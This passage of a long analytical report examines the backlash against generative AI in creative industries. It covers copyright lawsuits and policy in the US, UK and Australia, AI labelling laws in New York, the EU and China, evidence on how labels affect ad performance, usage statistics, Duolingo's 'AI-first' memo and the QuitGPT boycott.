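The leak produced a second round of protest, mostly from organisations. A coalition of rights holders sent Albanese a letter in October, released by the American publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026), and the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music and publishing interests, wrote in November. More than 400 cartoonists and comic artists then signed their own letter in four days, complaining that nobody had consulted them, The Point reported on 4 December (*'Disbelief and anger'*, 2026). The government had not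 yet chosen a model. Hamilton Locke expects draft legislation in early 2027 (*No free pass for AI*).

The Australian case suggests that a promise won from ministers can weaken quickly once large investments depend on breaking it. It also shows why the British government's careful wording matters, since that government has ruled nothing out and could change its position without breaking a promise.

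### In America, judges and settlements

The United States has not passed a law on AI training. Instead, copyright owners sue, and developers answer that the copying was "fair use". Judges decide this case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. According to the UK government, owners had brought more than 70 such cases by March 2026. Results have varied, both in these cases and in two in Europe.

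| Dispute | Result |
|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence | February 2025: a judge rejects fair use, because Ross had copied legal summaries to build a rival research tool |
| Authors and Anthropic | June 2025: training on lawfully bought books is fair use, but building a library of pirated ones is not. Anthropic agrees in September to pay $1.5 billion |
| Authors and Meta | June 2025: Meta wins, because the authors had not produced evidence of harm to their market |
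| Universal Music and Udio | October 2025: settlement, with a licence for a new service |
| Warner Music and Suno | November 2025: settlement, with a licence |
| Getty Images and Stability AI (Britain) | November 2025: Getty loses its main copyright claim |
| GEMA and OpenAI (Germany) | November 2025: a Munich court rules against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce |

The Anthropic settlement shows why lawsuits change companies' behaviour faster than ridicule does. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, and the case covered roughly half a million books, so Anthropic faced possible damages of about $375 million to $75 billion. It settled for around $3,000 a book. A company facing that range would have settled whether or not the public cared about authors.

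The ruling also limits what authors can expect. If buying one copy of a book is enough, a developer can train on it for the price of a paperback, and the author gets a normal royalty on one sale. The judge in the Meta case read the law differently. He thought that training would often be unlawful if AI-made books flooded the market and cut sales of human ones, but said that the authors in the case had failed to show this. Recent research on self-published novels found that books with a lot of AI text take sales from others. This is the kind of evidence he had in mind, though authors would still have to connect the lost sales to a particular company's model.

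The music settlements changed the products. Udio, which generates songs from a prompt, stopped letting users download what they had made, because Universal wanted the songs to stay inside the service. Udio's customers were furious, an unusual case of backlash from people who use generative AI. Companies have also bought licences before anyone won a judgment against them. News Corp signed with OpenAI in 2024, and the *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI at the time, licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. The UK government says the licensing market is still growing but few details are public, so it is hard to tell how much of the money reaches individual creators.

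Getty's lawsuit against Stability will not decide whether training AI in Britain without a licence is lawful, even if Getty wins its appeal. Getty, which sells stock photographs, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to reverse the rest of the ruling.

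Lawsuits explain most changes in how developers obtain training material better than protests do. The companies changed their practices after a ruling or in a settlement with a particular plaintiff, on terms the plaintiff had asked for. Protests may have encouraged some copyright owners to sue, but record companies have always been quick to do so.

### Would strict rules send training abroad?

Developers argue that they will train models wherever the law allows it, so a country with strict rules would lose investment without helping its artists. Copyright is territorial, meaning that copying is governed by the law of the place where it happens. A company that copies a British novel in Virginia is subject to American law, and can then sell the model in Britain.

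Anthropic and OpenAI have both pressed Australia over copyright rules they see as obstacles to training AI there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked to meet the treasurer in April 2026 to discuss obstacles to training, "particularly copyright reform", according to official notes quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*. In September, OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company wasn't ready to talk about training in Australia until it got past the copyright barriers. Dean Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, replied that money offered on condition that a country rewrites its property law "is not investment". He said his members would be glad to see training in Australia under licence, and offered to negotiate a price.

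Ormston's offer is less simple than it sounds, because a collecting society can license only its own members' songs, while a language model learns from billions of web pages. Most of those pages' owners belong to no such society, and nobody can negotiate with all of them. This is more a reason to pay for the material through some collective scheme than to take it for free. In December 2025 an Indian government paper proposed a compulsory licence of this kind, which would let developers train on anything they had lawful access to but require them to pay.

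The evidence that strict copyright law drives away AI investment is mixed. The UK government accepts that flexible laws encourage companies to train models in a country, but it is unsure whether reform would bring much investment to Britain, where many start-ups adapt models that others have trained elsewhere. Anthropic signed its first data centre deal in Australia in September 2026 despite the country's existing law, though Information Age expects it to use the site to run its models, not train them, unless the law changes. Strict copyright seems to affect what companies do in their data centres more than whether they build any. But Anthropic has also linked a far larger sum to certainty about copyright, and outsiders can't know how much of it would go elsewhere.

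Rowland has used the territorial point differently, arguing that AI companies are already taking Australian work and that few artists can afford to sue overseas. On that view, a licence scheme that pays artists something is better than a right nobody can enforce. The cartoonist Jess Harwood called the argument "insane" and compared it to abolishing criminal law because crime still exists. Her comparison misses part of Rowland's point, since Australia can punish a thief in Sydney but not a company that copies a cartoon in California. Some respondents to the British consultation favoured a third option, applying a country's copyright rules to any model sold there, wherever the company trained it. The disclosure that campaigners demand would also be more useful under that approach, because copyright owners could then check models trained abroad.

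### A cultural backlash or a property claim?

The campaigns demanded permission and payment, although their singers, silent records and front pages made them look like a cultural revolt. Nobody in the Lords opposed AI music on aesthetic grounds. Cathy Wilcox, president of the Australian Cartoonists Association, compared the developers to somebody who takes goods from a shop because paying is too difficult. APRA launched the Not AI's to Take campaign in November with backing from authors, record companies and *The Guardian*. The campaign's website, *Protect Australian Creativity* (2026), opens its case with a figure of $70.3 billion for the creative and media sector's contribution to the economy. These objections are about consent and jobs, and most of the organisations making them are happy to sell licences. *The Guardian* itself had made a deal with OpenAI in February 2025.

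Newspapers were also parties to the dispute they were covering. In Britain they gave the campaign their front pages, publicity that no group of illustrators could have afforded. Readers therefore saw far more of the copyright owners' case than of the developers', so the volume of coverage is a poor guide to how much the public cared.

Ordinary people seem to have cared less than professionals did, judging by signature counts. The British petition on training data had a little over 10,000 signatures after the government replied, and it needed 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. The Australian campaign's website showed 1,339 at one point, though the campaign was then new. The July letter had more than 7,000 names, but it represented songwriters, authors, journalists and others with a direct stake.

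Public feeling may still have mattered. Japan, Singapore and the European Union all passed their copyright exceptions between 2018 and 2021, when few people had heard of generative AI. Rights holders lobbied then too, and secured an opt-out in Europe, but they could not stop the exceptions. Since 2022, Britain has twice backed away from an exception, and Australia has ruled one out and then been embarrassed by a leak that seemed to describe one. The rights holders' case became easier to explain once anybody could type a prompt and get back a song. Much more money was also at stake, which gave them a stronger reason to fight.

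## Do labelling laws come from the backlash, and what do labels do?

British campaigners failed to get a law requiring AI developers to disclose what they had copied. Governments have been more willing to require labels on finished work, and New York, the European Union and China now require them on some AI-made material. Labels suit people who object to a work because AI made it better than any other legal remedy does, because they let those people avoid the work without banning anything. If dislike of AI-made culture has produced a law by itself, it is probably a labelling law.

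### What the three laws require

| | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a label | Synthetic performers in visual advertisements | Output of generative tools (hidden mark); deepfakes and some text on public affairs (visible notice) | AI-made text, pictures, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Who adds it | The business that produces the advertisement | The tool's supplier (hidden mark); the professional user (visible notice) | The AI service, the person who posts, and the platform |
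| In force | 9 June 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Highest fine | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set by existing internet laws |

New York's law is the narrowest. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a business must "conspicuously disclose" a synthetic performer only if it actually knows that one appears in its advertisement. Newspapers, broadcasters and billboard owners that carry the advertisement aren't liable. The law exempts audio advertisements, advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words, and advertisements for films, programmes and games that use the synthetic performer in the same way.

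The definition covers figures made with any "software algorithm", so older computer animation could count if it passes for a human performer. It excludes anyone viewers could identify, so an advertiser has to label an invented model but not a digital replica of a famous actor, though the actor may be able to sue under other laws. New York would require a label for the people in McDonald's Dutch film but not for Coca-Cola's AI-made lorries and polar bears.

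The European rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, is nearly the reverse. It defines a deepfake as AI-made content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An AI copy of a real actor qualifies, but an AI-generated model who looks like nobody in particular may not. Makers of obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work may disclose in a way that doesn't spoil it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving makers of tools already on the market until February 2027 to add the hidden marks. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a shorter delay, to 2 December 2026.

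According to *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, China requires both explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data. Platforms must check for the implicit labels and mark posts that seem AI-made, even if the user hasn't declared them. In New York, labelling depends on the advertiser.

### Where the rules came from

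New York's law was first proposed before the backlash began. Linda Rosenthal, a member of the state assembly, introduced the first version on 29 March 2021, before the public had image generators. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2021) already contained the fines of $1,000 and $5,000. It was much broader than the final law, since it covered any AI-made voice, picture or likeness that imitated a human one. It also required advertisers to state that artificial models did not depict a real person.

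The bill then spent years in committee. When Senator Michael Gianaris introduced a Senate version in May 2023, the sponsor's memo described its purpose as requiring disclaimers and consent for deepfakes in advertising and on social media. In June 2024, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6859A* (2023), Gianaris replaced "synthetic media" with "synthetic performer", but the new memo still described the target as deepfakes. The law firm MSK's *New York State Legislature's Preliminary Response to AI* (2025) quotes the final bill's justification, which warned that synthetic performers and manipulated media "contribute to a false news narrative". None of these stated purposes concerns ugly or soulless advertising.

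The new wording suited the actors' union better than it suited the bill's official purpose of preventing deception. A synthetic performer copies nobody, so it is poorly suited to faking the news, but it competes directly with actors for work. The law firm Loeb & Loeb notes that the final definition closely follows the one in SAG-AFTRA's contract for advertisements. Hochul signed the bill at the union's New York office, according to NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*. The strongest organised support came from people whose objection was about jobs.

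The outcry was at most a contributing cause. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, three months before Tilly Norwood made headlines, so that episode can't have shaped it. Earlier episodes may have helped the bill get out of committee, but the union's support explains that at least as well.

Europe and China further weaken the case that labelling laws come from the backlash. The European Commission's draft AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, three weeks after Rosenthal's bill, already required people to disclose deepfakes. Negotiators added the duty to mark all AI output in 2023, because ChatGPT and the image generators had made fakes so easy to produce. The act's preamble mentions misinformation, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers.

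China's internet regulator acted first. It ordered clear marks on AI-made audio and video in rules that took effect in January 2020, and extended them in November 2022, days before ChatGPT came out. Chinese illustrators later protested against AI art, but by then the state already had labelling rules, which it justified mainly by the need to control false information. All three governments therefore adopted labels because they feared fakes. Wider use of generative AI made the rules broader and more urgent, and would have done so even without the backlash against the Christmas advertisements.

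### Who fought New York's law?

The main opponents were advertisers. Anderson's *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition Over Broad Scope* set out the objections of the 4As, the advertising agencies' trade body, which national associations of advertisers and broadcasters supported. The 4As argued that the bill would cover techniques agencies had used for years, such as computer animation and combining separate shots. It also objected that the bill did not define "conspicuous" and that agencies would have to make separate New York versions of national campaigns. Its last argument was that the union's new contract already covered synthetic performers, so a law might upset a careful compromise. This argument is weak, because compensating actors does not inform viewers.

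The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued in *S.1228-C (Gianaris) / A.606-B (Rosenthal)* that broad rules lead to over-labelling. If every digitally enhanced advertisement carries a disclosure, the Council asked, "what is the value of the disclosure?"

The opponents won some changes. The version they opposed covered audio performances and, in Anderson's reading, could have applied to everyone from the brand to the broadcaster. The final law covers neither audio nor the media that carry an advertisement. But legislators kept the "software algorithm" wording and left "conspicuous" undefined.

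The federal government has been a more distant threat. In December 2025, just after Hochul signed the bill, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the order can't do so itself. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman wrote in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* (2026) that the order left the future of New York's law unclear, but the law took effect on schedule. American courts usually allow states to require short factual statements in advertising, so this law would be harder to overturn than most.

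In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a multi-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. Senator Blackburn negotiated a compromise but then abandoned it, partly because it might have weakened Tennessee's protection for musicians against voice cloning. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Complaints about cloning voices without consent thus helped to preserve state AI laws in general, including New York's.

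### What does a label cost an advertiser?

The most quoted figures come from a study by Hyesoo Lee and Anindya Ghose of New York University with Vilma Todri and Panagiotis Adamopoulos of Emory University. They compared picture advertisements designed by human experts, human designs altered by AI, and advertisements AI had made from scratch. After a laboratory experiment, they ran the advertisements in a real campaign for beauty products on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and apps.

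People clicked on fully AI-made advertisements up to 19% more often than on human-made ones, according to Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), which reprints the study's abstract. Human-made advertisements altered with AI did no better than the originals. In the laboratory, people found the altered pictures less realistic, but found the fully AI-made ones easy to take in and more emotionally engaging. Disclosing that AI was involved cut clicks by up to 31.5%.

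The 31.5% figure compares labelled AI advertisements with unlabelled human-made ones, not with unlabelled AI ones, as The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* gives click rates of 3.73% for human-made advertisements, 4.44% for fully AI-made ones and 2.56% for labelled ones. Dataïads sells AI advertising software, so it has a commercial interest in the 19% figure, but its rates match both published percentages.

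If a human-made advertisement drew 1,000 clicks, an unlabelled AI-made one shown to the same number of people would draw about 1,190, and a labelled one about 685, or 31.5% fewer than the human-made one. The label would therefore reduce the AI-made advertisement's clicks by about 505, or 42%. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* words the result more loosely, so the 31.5% could instead be read as a drop from 1,190. That would leave about 815 clicks, still fewer than the human-made advertisement gets.

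The campaign had only 105,999 views and 4,026 clicks, spread over ten versions of the advertisements. An even split would give each version about 400 clicks, so the 19% gain comes to about 75 clicks per version. It was also a single campaign in a trade where buyers care whether the hair or skin in the picture is real. The 19% probably doesn't hold for advertising in general. *AI in disguise*, the far larger Taboola study by Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, found no such gain on average. It drew on more than 16 billion views, according to Netzer (2026).

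Labels have mostly had negative effects in laboratory studies. *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* (2025) reports an experiment with 304 people in which a disclosure lowered trust in both the advertisement and the organisation behind it, although part of the effect was positive.

### Two field experiments that disagree

*Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, by He, Huang and Meng, reports an experiment with shampoo advertisements on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, in the summer of 2023. The company's employees wrote some of the texts, ChatGPT wrote others, and the two wrote the rest together. Each of the 435 posts reached about 48,000 people. Without labels, all three kinds did equally well. Responses rose by 48.1% when the same text opened with a statement that ChatGPT had written it, and by 30.6% when the statement credited a person and ChatGPT together.

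He and colleagues attributed the rise more to attention than to approval. People mostly clicked to read the full post, and did not "like" it much more often. ChatGPT was a novelty in 2023, and a label that made people curious then may well bore them by 2026. The experiment also had few labelled posts, because Weibo banned such labels several days after the experiment began. Two years later the Chinese government made labels compulsory.

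Choi and colleagues tested labels on a car-selling website in Asia, with 152,634 users, between November 2024 and August 2025. The site showed shoppers a short summary of other buyers' reviews, labelled "AI-Generated", "Human Editor-Generated" or not at all. For summaries that listed both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label raised requests for a dealer appointment from 2.5% to 3.0%, but cut purchases from 70 to 38 in groups of similar size.

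Their explanation is that shoppers believed the AI label. They assumed that a program had read every review, so they took both the praise and the criticism more seriously, and because the cars cost around $62,000 each, the criticism mattered more. When the summary contained only praise, the label did not reduce purchases. The purchase counts are small, and a review summary is information rather than a cultural work. But the experiment shows that an AI label can reduce sales even when shoppers don't dislike AI, so not every fall in sales after a label is a label penalty.

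### The incentive to hide AI use

An advertiser who expects to lose 505 clicks by telling the truth has a reason not to. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of that choice for people who publish on a platform such as YouTube. A creator can make a work by hand, use AI and say so, or use AI and hide it. A human-made work is worth 1. An AI-made one is worth *v*, which may be higher or lower, and costs less to make. If it carries a label, viewers value it at only a fraction *f* of *v*. The platform catches hidden AI use with probability *β*. A creator who is caught suffers the label discount, a further loss of trust *k* and a penalty *p*. Before the platform takes its share, the creator can expect to earn:

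- by disclosing: *f* × *v*
- by hiding: *β* × (*f* × *k* × *v* − *p*) + (1 − *β*) × *v*

Suppose that AI work is as good as human work (*v* = 1), a label cuts its value by 40% (*f* = 0.6), the platform catches 60% of hidden cases, and being caught cuts the labelled value by another 20% (*k* = 0.8). Disclosing earns 0.6. Hiding earns 0.688 on average, minus 0.6 times the penalty. Disclosing therefore earns more only if the penalty exceeds about 15% of what a human-made work earns. If a label cuts the value by 70%, the penalty has to exceed about 41%. The more an audience dislikes AI, the larger the penalty needed to make creators disclose it.

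In the model, creators whose viewers mind AI use most therefore make the work by hand, those whose viewers hardly mind disclose it, and those in between are tempted to hide it. As AI improves, a profit-seeking platform first punishes hiding strictly, then lightly, and eventually not at all, because strict enforcement drives away work that viewers would have enjoyed. Requiring disclosure benefits the platform only when AI is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money, and it always lowers creators' total earnings.

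The model assumes that people wrongly accused of using AI can appeal at no cost, but the illustrator Ben Moran's ban from r/Art contradicts this. It also assumes that viewers keep fully trusting unlabelled work, however many creators hide their use of AI. In practice, viewers who discover a few hidden cases may start to doubt all unlabelled work, including work by people who never used AI.

At the study's click rates, an advertiser in New York could gain more by omitting the label than it would lose in fines. It would get about 18,800 more clicks for every million views, worth $9,400 at 50 cents a click, while the first fine is $1,000 and the state may never impose it. A famous brand would risk more than the fine, because newspapers would report the violation, but few people would notice if a small seller of skin cream left out the label.

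### Who checks?

Enforcement in New York depends on complaints. Consumers can't sue under the law, and the attorney general's office said it was already receiving complaints, according to Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*, which cites Bloomberg Law. The law doesn't name an enforcer. It also doesn't define what counts as one violation, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, so a campaign that runs ten thousand times could bring one fine or ten thousand. Counting each showing separately would greatly change the sums above. Complaints also depend on viewers noticing synthetic performers, and those realistic enough to need a label are by definition hard to spot.

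Google's system shows how one company interprets the various rules. In July 2026 it introduced a panel called "How this ad was made", which people reach through a small menu on the advertisement (Sharma, 2026, *Expanding AI transparency in ads*). Google fills in the panel automatically when an advertiser uses Google's AI tools, and asks other advertisers to declare AI use. A label appears on the advertisement itself only in places that require one, including the European Union, India and New York, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*. Elsewhere almost nobody will see the information, because few people open such menus.

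In those places, Google labels any advertisement that its maker declares as AI-created or AI-edited. An advertiser in New York who declares using AI to tidy a background can receive a label that the state's law doesn't require, and lose clicks because of it. This gives even law-abiding advertisers a reason not to declare their use of AI.

### Will people go on noticing?

Labels could give dislike of AI a lasting effect in the market. Polls suggest many people want to avoid AI-made work, and the click study suggests some do once they are told. But people soon stop heeding a warning that appears everywhere. Since the 1980s California has required businesses to warn customers about chemicals linked to cancer, and so many shops, cafés and car parks display the notice that hardly anyone changes plans because of it.

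People could also learn to ignore AI labels if the labels cover every use of AI. The same words would appear on an ad with an invented spokeswoman and an ad with a retouched sky, so a viewer who minded only the spokeswoman would stop paying attention to them. Nobody seems to have followed the same audience through months of labelled advertising, and the Google and Weibo campaigns were one-offs, so how quickly this would happen is a guess.

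New York's narrower rule has a better chance of working. It applies to AI-made people, which Britons told YouGov they disliked most in advertising, and an advertiser can avoid the label by hiring an actor or showing no people. But an advertiser might comply with a second of small print, like the notice that Coca-Cola's viewers missed in 2024. Rosenthal has since proposed a bill, the New York State Assembly's *A11683*, that would keep the label on screen for as long as the synthetic performer appears. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* reported in June 2026 that California was considering a law like New York's. If other large states adopt it, national advertisers will find one labelled version cheaper than several, and viewers in states without such a law will see the label too.

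## Has the backlash slowed the use or the building of AI?

People need a label to avoid AI-made advertisements, but anybody can decline to open a chatbot. Deep hostility to AI-made culture might therefore show in how many people use generative AI. It might also show in how much companies build, both new models and the data centres (large buildings full of computers) that train and run them. Use and building don't have to rise or fall together. A town can block a data centre while most of its residents use ChatGPT, and companies can keep building for years with investors' money after customers lose interest.

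### How many people use it

OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and more than 100 million pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report from December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. In February it had 900 million weekly users. It passed a billion in under four years, compared with eight and a half for Facebook, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google said early in 2026 that its Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. These are the companies' own counts, and the totals can't be added together because one person can use several chatbots.

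In the United States, 75% of adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and 30% use it daily (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*). CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has a reason to publish high figures for AI use.

The polling company Gallup has no such interest. It has asked employees about AI at work since 2023, when 21% said they used it at least a few times a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The later results below also draw on Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and Kemp's (2026) *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

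| US employees who use AI at work | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Late 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The figures in the first column have grown more slowly since February, which might be an effect of the backlash. Gallup, however, says that whether employees use the tools depends on whether their manager supports it, whether AI fits their work and whether they see any value in it. Daily use also varies a great deal by industry, from 44% in technology to between 8% and 17% in most others.

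People who use AI at work usually use it for a small part of the day. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. It took up only 6.3% of all working hours.

Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) show that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months. Gallup's figure is about twice as high, at 49%, because it measures the share of employees whose employer has adopted AI, while the Census Bureau counts every workplace equally, whatever its size. More than 60% of publishing and computing firms use AI, but American statistics count software companies as part of the publishing industry.

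So far, businesses have found AI more useful than profitable. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. But the share who said it had contributed to their company's operating profit was almost the same as a year before. If firms cut back on AI, disappointing returns are a likelier reason than public distaste.

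### Why do worried people use it?

Concern about AI rose earlier than use did. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out. That rise accounts for nearly all of the increase Pew has measured since 2021. The share was still 52% in June 2026, while the share of employees using AI at work had grown from 21% to 53% over those three years. People kept adopting AI despite their concern, which did not ease as they got used to it.

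Many of the adults who are mainly concerned about AI must also have used it. If 52% of adults are mainly concerned and 75% have used generative AI, at least 27% of adults are in both groups, which is at least half of those who are concerned. This is a rough minimum because the surveys were run by different organisations some months apart, and the people counted as users may include some who tried a chatbot only once.

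A person can reasonably object to AI and still use it. Most people use AI for chores that nobody admires them for doing by hand. Frequent users at work say they now spend less time searching and writing (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Objections to AI-made culture mostly concern what other people publish, so someone who hates AI posters can ask ChatGPT to explain a tax form without contradicting themselves. Some employees also have little choice about the tools they use.

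Young adults were the most likely to tell Pew that they would like a painting less if AI had made it, but they are also the most likely to have used ChatGPT. In 2025, 58% of Americans under 30 had used it, compared with 34% of all adults.

### The Ghibli pictures

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT. Within a day or two, people were using it to redraw photos of their weddings and pets in the style of Studio Ghibli, which made *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture on X, and the White House posted a Ghibli-style image of a weeping woman under arrest.

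Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. They also shared a 2016 clip in which the studio's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, called a piece of computer animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a demonstration of a zombie-like figure that dragged itself along by its head, not to pictures like these, but the remark suited the critics' argument and spread widely.

The craze grew along with the criticism. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures in a little over a week. On 31 March Altman said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. OpenAI's own restrictions slowed the craze more than the criticism did. Because demand was so heavy, the company limited how many pictures people could make and delayed offering the feature to free users.

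OpenAI kept its policy of letting ChatGPT imitate a studio's style but not an individual living artist's. There is no evidence that the outcry affected the company or its users. If anything, heavy use caused the outcry, since few people would have argued about Ghibli pictures if only a few thousand hobbyists had made them.

The episode also suggests that people who love human art don't necessarily avoid AI. The pictures were popular because people loved the films, which animators draw largely by hand.

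People kept making pictures with ChatGPT after the Ghibli craze, whereas interest in OpenAI's Sora video app faded quickly. By November 2026 ChatGPT users were making 1.5 billion pictures a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with a manager at the company. That is about twice as many as during the craze. ChatGPT's weekly users have also more than doubled since then, from about 500 million, so the average user makes a little over one picture a week, about the same as during the craze.

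### Duolingo's "AI-first" memo

The best-measured case of commercial harm is Duolingo, the language-learning app. On 28 April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo saying the company would be "AI-first". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams could hire only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Two days later the company announced 148 new courses built with generative AI.

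Users were furious, especially on TikTok, where Duolingo had millions of followers. They complained mostly about jobs, and to a lesser extent about the quality of the lessons. In May, von Ahn posted a second memo saying that the company was hiring at the same speed as before. Willison (2025), who quoted the memo, had found it hard to tell whether the backlash was a real threat to the business or came from a loud minority, but thought the clarification showed that the company was taking it seriously. In August, von Ahn said that the first memo had lacked context and that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees (Coacci, 2025).

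Duolingo reports how many people use its app each day, so any damage from the backlash can be looked for in its user numbers. The figures come from its own reports, including *Form 8-K/A* (2026) and Duolingo (2025), and for 2026 from Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Daily users | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 40.5 million | 51% |
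| Q1 2025 | 46.6 million | 49% |
| Q2 2025 (the outcry) | 47.7 million | 40% |
| Q3 2025 | more than 50 million | 36% |
| Q4 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% |
| Q1 2026 | not given | below 23% |
| Q2 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% |
| Q3 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% |

Duolingo's growth in daily users fell by nine points in the quarter of the outcry. The company had forecast growth of 40% to 45%, and von Ahn told investors that it landed at the bottom of that range because of the reaction to the memo. Each point of growth equalled about 340,000 daily users, so even if Duolingo would otherwise have reached 45%, the outcry reduced its daily users by about 1.7 million, under 4% of the total. The app still had more users at the end of the quarter than at the beginning.

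The cause of the later slowdown is less clear. In August 2025 von Ahn believed that the impact was "in the past", according to Customer Experience Dive, but growth kept falling for three more quarters. In its February 2026 letter to shareholders, the company blamed its size and its efforts to make money from free users, such as showing them more advertisements, and did not mention the AI memo. Executives have an obvious motive for preferring that explanation, but it was also unflattering, and they acted on it by giving up more than $50 million in expected sales to make the free app less annoying.

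The outcry may have done some slower damage through Duolingo's marketing. The company had grown largely by word of mouth, helped by rude and funny posts, and it stopped publishing the edgier ones to calm people down. In November 2025 an analyst was still asking how far the company was from normal marketing in the United States, according to notes by Dolphin Research. Chatbots that can hold a conversation in Spanish were also becoming competitors over the same months, and the two effects can't be separated in the figures.

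Duolingo's users later came back to an app with more AI in it than the one they had been angry about, which counts against a lasting revolt. In 2026 the company moved its AI video calls, in which learners talk to a cartoon character, into a cheaper subscription that had about ten times as many subscribers. It also promised more AI speaking practice for everyone, including free users. Growth then picked up for two quarters in a row, and Sanders (2026), in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that sales also beat the company's expectations. Part of the recovery came from comparing the spring of 2026 with the weak spring of 2025, and management also credited a one-time campaign that let people restore a lost run of daily lessons.

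Other employers could learn from Duolingo to say less about AI and jobs. Lichtenberg, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reports that American employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October. They may have made fewer such cuts or given a less inflammatory reason for them. Lichtenberg also reports that Goldman Sachs still sees AI holding down employment in marketing and graphic design.

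### Boycotts of ChatGPT

Organised boycotts of chatbots have had political causes more than cultural ones. The largest, QuitGPT, began early in 2026 after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political group supporting President Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon just after its rival Anthropic had fallen out with the military over limits on how Anthropic's models could be used.

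The boycott of ChatGPT was clearly visible in app data for a weekend. Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, reported that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The organisers claimed 1.5 million participants by early March, which would be about one in 600 of ChatGPT's users, but that count included people who had only shared the campaign.

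The boycott had no visible effect on OpenAI's user totals. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 900 million in February 2026, and reached a billion by the end of July, when BNN Bloomberg published *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Each increase took about five months, and the boycott came at the start of the second. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reports 1.2 billion by early November. These totals are so rounded that they could easily hide the loss of several million American users.

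The number of paying customers would be a better measure, since a company loses money as soon as someone cancels a subscription. In February, OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. In December, it had more than 100 million paying users. That is growth of at least two-thirds, whether or not the December figure includes business users.

Many of the people who left ChatGPT went to Claude, and the QuitGPT campaign encouraged them to switch. The campaign is therefore a better test of whether users can punish one AI company than of whether they will give up AI. Nobody has organised a boycott of comparable size over AI-made pictures or music.

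### Who stops a data centre?

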